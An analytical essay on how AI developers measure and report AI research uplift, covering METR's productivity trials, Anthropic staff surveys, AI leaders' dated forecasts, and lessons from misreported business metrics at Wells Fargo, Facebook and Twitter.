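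Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, fewer than half had used the AI code editor before, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the programmers' estimates of their speedup and the measured result still matters for interpreting surveys, but it comes from just 16 people. METR, which ran the trial, knows of no other study that both surveyed and timed the same people on the same measure (METR 2026).

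### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR (2026) started a larger trial with newer tools, covering 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the newcomers, though both margins of error include zero.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing. More programmers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half of their work without AI. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.) Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

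A few such tasks can make a large difference. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 with AI, and two that take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a threefold speedup. If the programmer holds back the two long tasks, the trial can find a speedup of only 1.1.

Even the timing became unreliable, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent was busy and could not easily say how long a task had taken. One programmer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

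Programmers seem to have some idea of where AI helps. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. People may therefore be better at ranking tasks by how much AI helps than at estimating the size of the gain.

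METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably cause "material acceleration", so the effect has reversed since early 2025. It is less clear whether people have become better at judging it. Another year of practice should help programmers, but they now hand whole tasks to agents, so they have fewer recent memories of how long the work takes by hand.

### Twofold, fourfold, twelvefold

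The typical estimate that Anthropic's staff gave of their own uplift was about 2 in both of the first two surveys, then rose to 4 and later to 12:

| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Their productivity gain from the model | Median about 2, mean over 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Their productivity gain from the model | Median 2, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
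| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 research staff, on the messaging service Slack | Their output compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway | Median about 4 |
| Internal models, autumn 2026 | Staff, informally | Their uplift | About 12 |

The growth from 2 to 12 would still be real if staff always exaggerated by the same factor, but the surveys differ in who answered and what they estimated. Anthropic chose heavy users for the Opus 4.5 survey, and they presumably gain more from AI than their colleagues. The figure of 12, which Cotra relays, comes from informal reports, and people may be more likely to volunteer a report if their experience was impressive. Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat lower than 4, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant.

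Estimates of how much AI helps depend heavily on whether people are asked about speed or value. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers, most of them outside the AI companies. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. METR thinks the gap comes from extras that are quick to make with AI but not really needed, such as an interactive dashboard.

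Anthropic's March question tried to exclude such extras by specifying projects that staff would have worked on regardless. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys still think of their current tasks. If the fourfold figure actually measures speed, and the ratio of value to speed is the same as for METR's respondents, the gain in value would be between 1.9 and 2.7 times.

Very high estimates are especially suspect. Seven people in METR's survey put their gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

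There is more than one way to correct the surveys by the error found in that trial, and the results differ. Someone who reports a fourfold speedup believes that an hour's work now takes 15 minutes. In the trial, tasks took about 1.5 times as long as the programmers believed. Applying that ratio would turn the 15 minutes into 22 and the fourfold speedup into 2.7. The error can also be measured as a share of the time the work takes without AI, which was 39% in the trial. For an hour's work, that would add 23 minutes to the 15 and reduce the speedup to 1.6.

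| Speedup reported | Corrected by the ratio | Corrected by percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 8.1 | 2.1 |

The trial doesn't show which correction is right for large speedups, because nobody in it came close to a fourfold gain. It is a good reason to distrust the figure of 12, but it doesn't settle whether the replacement should be 8 or 2.

### A survey that leaned towards reassurance

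Staff surveys can also produce underestimates. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on the same survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

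METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects to the answers staff could choose from. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 49%. If all 16 staff had put it at 40%, Anthropic would have got a unanimous "unlikely", even though they saw a serious chance that the model could soon do the job.

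METR also suspected that the survey's title and one of its labels nudged respondents towards the answer that avoided ASL-4, a level of capability that calls for stricter safeguards. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and the label, on the table containing the key question, mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic opened the survey by explaining that the answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, and METR thought it reasonable to mention this purpose.

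Five of the 16 gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic sent those five direct messages and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It found no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that people may feel less free to speak with their employer than in a survey.

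Contacting only the worried respondents causes a bias even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose that five of 16 people really think the model could replace a researcher, but two of them tick the reassuring box by mistake, and two of the other 11 tick the worrying box by mistake. The count of worrying answers is five, because the mistakes cancel out. If the company then checks only those answers, it corrects two mistakes and misses the other two, so the count falls to three.

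In Anthropic's survey the count fell from five to zero, but one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this treated a missing answer as a negative one. It suggested that it would be more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer directly. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

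METR classed the coarse answers and its general doubt that staff can judge such things as significant problems. It classed the title, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor. That seems lenient on the follow-ups, because almost a third of the survey's answers were worrying at first and the follow-ups removed all of them.

If the same 16 people were like the programmers in the 2025 trial, they probably overstated their own uplift. But the design of the replacement question pushed their other answers towards understatement, so a reader can't discount everything staff report by the same amount.

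### What if the fourfold figure were true?

Anthropic published the March result in April, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, and called it "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim literally, as if AI let every employee do everything four times as fast, to see what would follow. (Redwood is a nonprofit that works on AI safety.)

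If that were true, Redwood would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, and to match human researchers at AI research in 2.5 years instead of five. But Redwood did not believe it. It guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering alone. It also thought that well-informed Anthropic staff would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4.

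Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also been more cautious than the staff. In a podcast released in February 2026, he estimated that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%. That same month, the median respondent to the Opus 4.6 survey reported a doubling. The two figures measure different things, since a company can speed up much less than its individual engineers do. But by Redwood's formula for converting labour into progress, a true doubling of labour would speed up progress by about 30%, which is still more than Amodei's estimate.

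Redwood mainly complained that outsiders could not tell what "4x" meant. It might mean that staff would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI, or that the company would need four times as many people. Neither is worth as much as making everyone four times as fast. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it, and to admit it if the survey had been quick and low-effort.

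Some readers replied that the figure was an honest overestimate, because staff who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it has sped up and not yet of the slower tasks that now fill their day. Another reader asked what evidence Redwood would ever accept. Redwood's author answered that talking to Anthropic's staff and using the model provided evidence besides the survey. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't check private conversations any more than they can check a private poll. Anthropic responded to the complaint by publishing more about its method in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7.

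Evidence from the autumn made a large uplift more plausible. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had increased by a factor of about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused all of that increase, Redwood's formula implies that it multiplied research labour by between 2 and 12. The staff's fourfold estimate is well within that range, and their twelvefold estimate is at the top of it.

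This does not prove that the March poll was right. METR's figure covers a whole year, during which the models improved a great deal, so an uplift of 1.55 in April could have grown much larger by October. METR also interviewed staff for its assessment, so its estimate may partly reflect their beliefs. But there is now less reason than in April to dismiss the fourfold figure on the grounds that people always exaggerate.

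### What a better survey would need

A developer should ask the same question in every survey. METR asked about value in three ways, two of which it had designed to give roughly the same answer, and the medians still ranged from 1.4 to 2. A change of wording between surveys could therefore look like a 40% gain. One version asks how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. People find this harder to answer than a question about speed, but it is closer to what outsiders want to know.

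The developer should also choose respondents at random and press them all to reply. METR could not do this for its own survey, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. A company can do both, because it has a complete list of its staff and can give them time to answer. It also needs a large enough sample. With 16 randomly chosen people, the margin of error for the median runs from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest. A larger sample narrows that margin but doesn't correct a misjudgment that everyone shares.

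Redwood would rather hear from staff who understand the different meanings of uplift than from an unbiased sample, and METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity. These groups may be better at estimating AI's effect on the whole company, but a developer that picks its own experts can pick optimists. The developer could survey both a random sample and a panel of experts, and report the results separately.

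A company that publishes survey results should include the exact question, the answer options, how many people received the survey, and every answer before and after any follow-up. None of this would show a rival how to train a model, so the usual reason for redaction hardly applies. Redwood would prefer a third party to run the same survey at every company.

Finally, a developer can check its staff's judgment by timing their work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud describe a pilot in which everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. The pilot randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speedup of 1.8. Since everyone had some AI, nobody had a reason to refuse to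 take part or to hold back tasks.

A developer could run the same kind of trial on a random subset of the staff it surveys, and ask them to estimate the difference between the two models. If they guessed a factor of 3 and the measured factor was 1.8, outsiders would have an up-to-date measure of how much staff exaggerate, and could correct the survey answers accordingly. The correction would be most reliable for work similar to the trial task, because a script with a measurable running time suits AI unusually well, and eight hours is too short to test whether someone chose the right research project.

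Such a trial compares one model with another, so it can't directly measure the uplift over having no AI. METR (2026) tried to estimate that uplift from 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold on the tasks where staff used AI. This method takes far fewer resources than a trial, but the AI model's estimates need checking too, ideally against some tasks that people actually do without AI.

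## Do dated predictions keep AI leaders honest?

Staff who put their own uplift at 4 will never see a result that proves them right or wrong. But if an AI leader predicts in March that something will happen in September, anyone can check in September whether it did. That gives the leader a reason to be careful in March, even though making the prediction requires no sacrifice and nobody can check it yet.

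Models in which a speaker makes only one statement leave out the wish to be believed later, which is a reason to be honest. In 1985 Joel Sobel, who helped develop the standard model of cheap talk, studied a listener who hears from the same speaker many times and learns after each statement whether it was true. The listener doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. An enemy tells the truth while little is at stake, to pass for a friend, and lies once the stakes are high enough. A record of accurate statements about small matters is therefore weak evidence that a statement is true when the stakes are high.

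Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque (1992) considered executives, journalists and market gurus whose information is imperfect. Because even honest forecasters are sometimes wrong, a false forecast doesn't prove that anyone lied, and a dishonest forecaster can mislead people more than once. AI leaders can likewise pass off a false forecast as an honest mistake, since most people agree that AI is hard to predict.

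*Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) summarizes a more hopeful result from Stocken (2000). A manager will almost always report unverifiable information truthfully if the manager is patient enough, investors judge the record over a long enough period, and later earnings reports are a good enough check on the forecasts.

### When a lie pays

Suppose that being believed is worth v a year to a company, through cheaper capital and easier recruitment. A false forecast would bring a one-time gain of g, but a year later people would find out and never believe the company again. The discount factor δ is what a dollar due in a year is worth to the company today, so an impatient company has a low δ. Honesty pays if

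g ≤ δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 9v, so the company lies only for a gain worth more than nine years of being believed.

A share sale can make a lie worth telling. In November 2026 Anthropic and some of its shareholders set out to sell about $60 billion of shares, so a claim that raised the price by 1% would have brought the sellers about $600 million. If being believed were worth $100 million a year (an invented figure) and the yearly discount factor δ were 0.9, a lie would cost $900 million in lost credibility. A lie that raised the price by 1% wouldn't be worth telling, but one that raised it by 2% would, because it would bring in about $1.2 billion.

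How much someone loses by lying also depends on how likely people are to find out, how soon they do, and how long they remember. The table gives this loss as a multiple of v.

| Discount factor | People find out after one year | They find out after three years | They have an even chance of finding out after one year | They find out after one year but forget two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
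| 0.8 | 4 | 2.6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 17.1 | 9.5 | 1.9 |

A distant date only slightly weakens a patient company's incentive to forecast honestly. Vague wording weakens it more, because it is then doubtful that anyone will ever establish that the forecast failed. The incentive weakens most when the public soon forgets what was forecast.

The example leaves out the law, and including it may reverse the conclusion about share sales. Rogers and Stocken cite earlier work that found no bias in the forecasts companies made before raising money, when the threat of lawsuits is severe. *The timing of insider trading and management forecast credibility* likewise finds that executives make more accurate and more conservative forecasts before selling their own shares. A developer's claims may therefore be more careful in a prospectus than in podcasts the year before,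 when the leader is building a reputation and the risk of a lawsuit is lower.

Forecasters with nothing to sell can still distort their forecasts to look well informed. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in 2006 that the direction of the distortion depends on the reward. A forecaster who wants a reputation for good information is tempted to stay close to what everyone expects, because an odd forecast suggests bad information. If only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, each has reason to move away from the crowd, because being right alone is worth more. Competition for attention among AI leaders looks more like the prize contest, since whoever names the earliest date and turns out to be right becomes famous for it.

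### What happened when companies forecast their earnings

Earnings forecasts are a good test of whether dated predictions keep people honest, because companies publish audited results within months. Rogers and Stocken collected 955 forecasts of annual earnings that 600 companies made between 1996 and 2000, on average 191 days before the end of the financial year. To measure how hard it would be to catch a biased forecast, they combined five signs that a company's earnings were difficult to predict, including disagreement among analysts.

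When earnings were hard to predict, companies in financial trouble made more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones (t-statistic 9.0, where values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be chance). Companies in industries dominated by a few firms made more pessimistic forecasts (t-statistic −3.3), presumably to discourage new competitors. Frontier AI is also dominated by a few companies, which need a great deal of capital, and research acceleration is far harder to check than earnings. Their claims about it are therefore probably biased too, though not always toward optimism.

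Investors allowed for only some of the bias. When a forecast was better than analysts expected, share prices rose less if the company had reason to exaggerate. But investors did not initially discount bad news, although bad-news forecasts overstated earnings by an average of 1.8% of the share price, compared with 1.5% for good-news forecasts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prices adjusted for the bias in bad news over the following weeks. The published version, Rogers and Stocken (2005), also looked at lawsuits and insider trading as incentives, and again found that investors allowed for predictable bias more efficiently for one kind of news than the other.

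According to the theory of hard and soft information, unwelcome admissions are more credible than boasts, but a company that has to admit something can still leave part of it out. Anthropic's statement in August that its speedup was "not yet" twofold may have been credible partly because it was modest, but METR still found it less informative than it should have been.

Surprisingly, a company's previous forecast error did not significantly predict its next one, even among companies that had made an earlier forecast. Investors nevertheless value a reputation for accuracy, according to the research review *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?* (Miller, 2009). They also respond more to precise forecasts with numerical detail.

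In *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003) distinguished "soft talk" from supporting statements that investors could later verify, such as a forecast of sales. Companies used soft talk about equally often with good-news and bad-news forecasts. Bad-news forecasts always moved share prices, but good-news forecasts did so only when verifiable statements came with them. By analogy, a developer that forecasts a dramatic speedup would be more believable if it also forecast several smaller results that outsiders could check along the way.

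### Ninety per cent of whose code?

AI leaders have made a handful of predictions specific enough to grade. The table gives their position in early December 2026.

| Who and when | What they predicted | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Missed for code in general, and about a year late at Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Not true even at Anthropic, but "may" allowed for that |
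| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI has an "intern-level" research assistant | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition and measurements |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI has "a legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open |

Amodei made the forecasts about code on 10 March 2025 (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). "The code" could mean the world's code, new code at leading software companies or Anthropic's own. Fortune (2025) reported the phrase that week as "90% of all the code produced", which is how most listeners would have understood it. On that reading the forecast failed badly. Only about 30% of code at Google used AI suggestions in June 2025, when the earliest deadline arrived. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast,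 graded against reality* (2026) lists the forecast as a miss.

The most charitable reading of Amodei's forecast is that he meant Anthropic's own code. Claude's reported share of that code was over 80% in May 2026 and over 90% in September, so a share of 90%, which Amodei expected within three to six months, took up to 18. The broader count that Anthropic's leaders have used would bring the date forward. The forecast is weak because people can choose the denominator after the event and move the result by a year.

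In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he had expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He was talking about broad progress over three years, and that margin is reasonable over such a period, but it would excuse almost any error in a forecast of three to six months.

### When is "powerful AI" due?

In the same week as the code forecast, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI, roughly meaning systems as intellectually able as Nobel laureates in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei was more cautious when he spoke to the Council on Foreign Relations. He said, with 70% or 80% confidence, that such models would take "another two years, three years, maybe four years", which means March 2027 to March 2029. He also said they would be able to do any remote work that a person does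 on a computer, including tasks that take weeks or months.

An outsider could almost grade that forecast, because it gives a range of dates, a probability and a demanding description. Mathematics arguably meets that description already. "A whole bunch of fields" and "anything you can do on a computer" are harder to judge, and people could argue for years over how many fields are enough. The company's narrower date, which came without a probability, arrives first.

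The two forecasts also show why one should grade a prediction by its exact words. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, Anthropic's written forecast will have been wrong and Amodei's spoken one right, although both came from the same company within a few days of each other.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's research goals in a livestream in October 2025. He called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), a reprint of an Engadget article. Neither goal had a definition, and "plausible" could mean a 20% chance or a 70% one.

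On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI had described some of this beforehand. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. The goal then was an "autonomous" intern, but by September the intern worked under human direction, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents still needed significant steering, especially on complex tasks.

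The definition also lacks a success rate, so a system that finished one multi-day task in ten could be said to carry out such tasks. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research lead, Tejal Patwardhan, told the company's annual conference on 29 September that its models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. That is impressive for a machine, but it suggests that the models fail at most day-long tasks without help, and tasks of several days are presumably harder.

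If OpenAI's measurements are right, it met the goal under its September definition, but it has not shown that it met the goal as Heaven reported it in March. Nobody can determine whether it met the original goal, because "intern-level" could fit either description. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment.

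That criticism is fair, though OpenAI did publish its definition and some evidence against itself, which let other people disagree. It also had little choice but to measure its internal systems itself, because outsiders can't use them. But it could have set the definition and the pass mark in October 2025 without revealing anything useful to a rival.

Two smaller details further weaken the discipline imposed by the dated prediction. OpenAI published the declaration under the company's name rather than an individual's, so no researcher's reputation depended on it (Fortune, 2026). After the goal was reached, Altman told the September conference that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would get there within 12 months, although at the time it had only called the goal plausible. Had the company missed the date, it could have pointed to that weaker wording.

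OpenAI's forecast of an intern was also a target, and the company controlled both the work and the date of the announcement. Businesses seem to like statements of this kind. *Management Earnings Forecasts and Other Forward-Looking Statements*, which compares earnings forecasts with looser projections, concludes that managers value control over their forward-looking statements more than they fear verification.

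The 2028 goal faces the same problem. OpenAI now describes it as an automated researcher, supervised by humans, that advances deep learning and alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions). In Heaven's article, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki pictured "a whole research lab in a data center". A single supervised researcher would be far easier to build than a whole laboratory. OpenAI still has more than a year to publish a test that distinguishes the two.

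### Were the leaders right after all?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected less progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most, as was the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders, whom critics often assume to be exaggerating because they have something to sell, were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. By Todd's rule of thumb, whatever they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

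Some forecasts of AI progress were far too low. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one, with a computer-checked proof. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September.

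Other forecasters did better on shorter-term questions. Epoch AI reviewed a survey about progress in 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, very close to the actual 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on several other benchmarks, but about 20 percentage points too low on one for cybersecurity. "Almost everyone" in Todd's title is therefore a little strong, at least for forecasts a year ahead.

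Only one of the five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger came true, which seems to contradict Todd. But the ledger records the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be among the most extreme, and it counts a prediction as correct only if it came true on time, whereas Todd looks at how late predictions were. On the most generous reading, Amodei's forecast about code is a miss by the ledger's standard but falls just inside Todd's range.

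Todd's finding is a good reason not to dismiss AI leaders' forecasts as sales talk, but it isn't evidence that fear for their reputations kept them honest. When progress is fast, anyone who predicted fast progress looks accurate. A leader who exaggerated before the technology caught up would have a record similar to that of a leader who knew from unreleased models what was coming. A slowdown in progress would help to tell them apart, but there wasn't one in the past 18 months.

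There is also little sign that missed predictions do AI leaders much harm. Anthropic was able to launch its share offering fourteen months after the last deadline for the "90 percent of the code" forecast had passed. Investors may reasonably have cared more about its revenue than about an off-the-cuff forecast. But if they forgive misses that easily, AI leaders belong in the last column of the earlier table, where the penalty for lying is smallest.

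### A prediction that a stranger could grade

A forecast needs everything that a factual claim about speed needs, such as a quantity and a population, and it also needs a deadline, a probability and a judge. Here is how OpenAI might have put its goal in October 2025:

"By 30 September 2026, one of our agents will finish at least half of 100 research tasks that took our researchers two to five days each. Nobody will help it after the opening instruction. An outside group will choose the tasks from our records once we have stopped changing the agent, and will grade the results. We put the chance of success at 70%."

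Someone who knew nothing about OpenAI could grade this prediction from the outside group's report. The prediction specifies in advance how much help is allowed and how many successes are enough. Choosing the tasks late stops the company from preparing the agent for them.

Stating a probability discourages exaggeration, provided that somebody scores the predictions. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a leader privately thinks a goal has a 60% chance. Stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²), while stating 90% gives 0.33 (0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9²), so a leader who cares about the score does best to be honest.

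One result is weak evidence of a leader's honesty, though. A leader who is right 75% of the time will miss at least two of any five independent forecasts more than a third of the time. If a leader makes only one or two gradeable forecasts a year, it could take a decade to distinguish bad luck from habitual exaggeration. Developers could shorten that time by publishing many small forecasts each quarter, such as benchmark scores, release dates and the share of test tasks their agents will finish alone.

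Miller recommends that companies also commit to explaining afterwards why a result differed from the forecast. Stocken makes a similar suggestion in Knowledge at Wharton, adding that investors may be more willing to accept the next forecast from a manager with a history of such explanations. These explanations would take an AI developer a page a year and would make it much harder to change a definition quietly.

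No one can directly check a forecast of research acceleration, but some of its consequences can be measured and compared with forecasts. A developer that believes AI has doubled its pace of research should be willing to predict that its released models will gain about twice as much on a public index over the next year as they used to in a year. If they gained no more than before, its belief would look doubtful. If they gained twice as much, the developer would deserve credit for its forecast, though extra chips or staff could have produced the same gain.

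## What do unaudited business metrics in finance teach?

A speedup figure in a share prospectus resembles a key performance indicator (KPI), an operating figure, such as active users or sales per square foot, that a company reports outside its audited accounts. Investors have used KPIs for decades, and they want them because they usually can't work out these figures from the accounts. Some well-known KPIs have turned out to be badly wrong.

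An auditor's opinion covers the financial statements and their notes, but KPIs usually appear in management's own discussion of the results. Auditors read that discussion for anything that contradicts the accounts, but they don't test the KPIs in it, and there is often no standard to test them against. Accounting rules define revenue, for example, but Twitter (2022) warned investors that its user count was "not based on any standardized industry methodology". The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, calls such measures the "forgotten middle" of company reporting because regulators have focused on adjusted profit figures and environmental data.

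### What stands in for an audit

US-listed companies must have internal controls over what they disclose, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify those controls in quarterly and annual reports. A prospectus has no such certification, but the law on its contents is stricter. If it contains an important false statement, people who bought the shares can sue the company even if the mistake was honest. They can also sue the underwriters, the banks that sell the offering, unless those banks made a reasonable investigation. Underwriters therefore question managers and ask for the documents behind the numbers. These enquiries are private, so readers of a prospectus can't tell how carefully the underwriters checked a particular figure.

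In its January 2020 *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition*, the SEC said that a company reporting a KPI should normally define it and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors, and how managers use it to run the business. The company should also consider whether the figure would mislead readers who did not know the estimates and assumptions behind it. If the company changes its method, it should consider disclosing the change, the reason for it, and its effect on the figures. If the change is large enough, the company may also need to recalculate earlier figures.

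A footnote adds that published metrics should not differ materially from those that managers use. WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020) advises companies to have their audit committees, the directors who oversee financial reporting, supervise the disclosure of these metrics. The SEC's guidance leaves much to the company's judgment, but a company that misleads investors by omitting something can break the law even if it followed the guidance.

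### Wells Fargo's unused accounts

The American bank Wells Fargo told investors for years how many of its products the average household had. It called this its cross-sell metric and presented it as proof that customers wanted what the bank sold. In May 2014 the figure was 6.17, up from 5.98 two years earlier, and the bank's target was 8.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2020) describes how the bank produced these numbers. Managers set sales targets that staff could not meet honestly, so thousands of employees forged signatures, opened accounts without permission or talked customers into products they did not need. Wells Fargo counted each product until the bank closed it for lack of use, which could take four years for debit cards, the largest category.

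In 2013 the metric rose by 0.11, and Wells Fargo announced a record. Of that rise, 0.04 came from adding a type of money-transfer account to the count, a change the bank did not disclose to investors. The rest came from products that customers had not used for at least a year, so the number of products in active use had not grown under the old definition.

Auditing the count would probably not have exposed this. The incentives led to worthless accounts, but those accounts existed and met the metric's definition, so an auditor would have counted them too.

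In December 2014 SEC staff asked Wells Fargo how it calculated the figure and whether the method had changed in the past five years. The SEC included much the same questions in its guidance five years later. The bank replied that the metric covered products "used" by customers, which executives knew was untrue. Months later executives began developing a second metric, "active cross-sell", and found that up to 10% of the products had gone unused in the past 12 months. That is about 0.6 products per household, three times the growth the bank had reported over the two years to May 2014. They considered publishing the new metric but never did, partly because they feared investors would ask about past sales practices.

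The internal controls also failed. The SEC's *Complaint* (2020) against Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, alleges that she signed statements assuring the chief executive and finance chief that its disclosures were accurate. The Los Angeles Times gave the first public warning in 2013, based on interviews with 35 current and former employees. The city of Los Angeles sued in 2015. When settlements in September 2016 confirmed the scale of the misconduct, the bank lost about $7.8 billion in market value.

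Wells Fargo later paid the SEC $500 million. Its former chief executive, John Stumpf, agreed to pay $2.5 million (SEC, 2020), and Tolstedt agreed to pay $3 million (SEC, 2023). The requirement to explain the metric did not keep the bank honest, but it led to a specific false statement that the SEC could later use against the bank.

### Errors of calculation at Facebook and Twitter

Facebook told advertisers how long people watched their videos on average, and in 2016 it admitted that it had calculated this figure incorrectly. It had divided the total viewing time by the number of views that lasted three seconds or more, when it should have divided by everyone who started the video. Suppose that 100 people start a video, and 40 leave after one second while 60 watch for 20 seconds. They watch for 1,240 seconds in all, an average of 12.4 seconds. Facebook would have divided by 60 and reported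 20.7 seconds, which is 67% too high.

Facebook put the overstatement at 60% to 80%, according to Meyer (2018), in *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics*. That implies that about four in ten viewers left within three seconds. Advertisers who sued claimed the overstatement was 150% to 900%, which would mean that six to nine in ten left. They also claimed that internal records showed Facebook had known about the problem since January 2015, well over a year before it told them. Facebook denied hiding anything. It agreed to pay $40 million to settle the case but still called it "without merit", according to Morris (2019), in *Facebook Will Pay $40 Million to Settle Advertiser Lawsuits*.

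Facebook's definition of the metric was sound, but its calculation did not follow the definition. Facebook posted a notice about the error on a help page for advertisers, and an advertising agency wrote to its clients. The error became widely known after the Wall Street Journal obtained the agency's letter, which Peng quotes from the newspaper in *Facebook and left censoring* (2016). An attentive outsider could have suspected a problem earlier, because one restaurant advertisement had an average view of 100%, as if everybody had watched to the end (Marketplace, *Facebook miscalculated video numbers for two years*, 2016).

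Twitter's errors were much smaller. In 2017 it admitted that it had overcounted its users by 1 to 2 million a quarter since 2014 by including people who used certain outside apps. It cut its monthly users for one quarter from 328 million to 326 million. CBS News' *Twitter says it overstated user numbers for three years* reports that the shares rose nearly 15% that morning because the company's results had beaten expectations.

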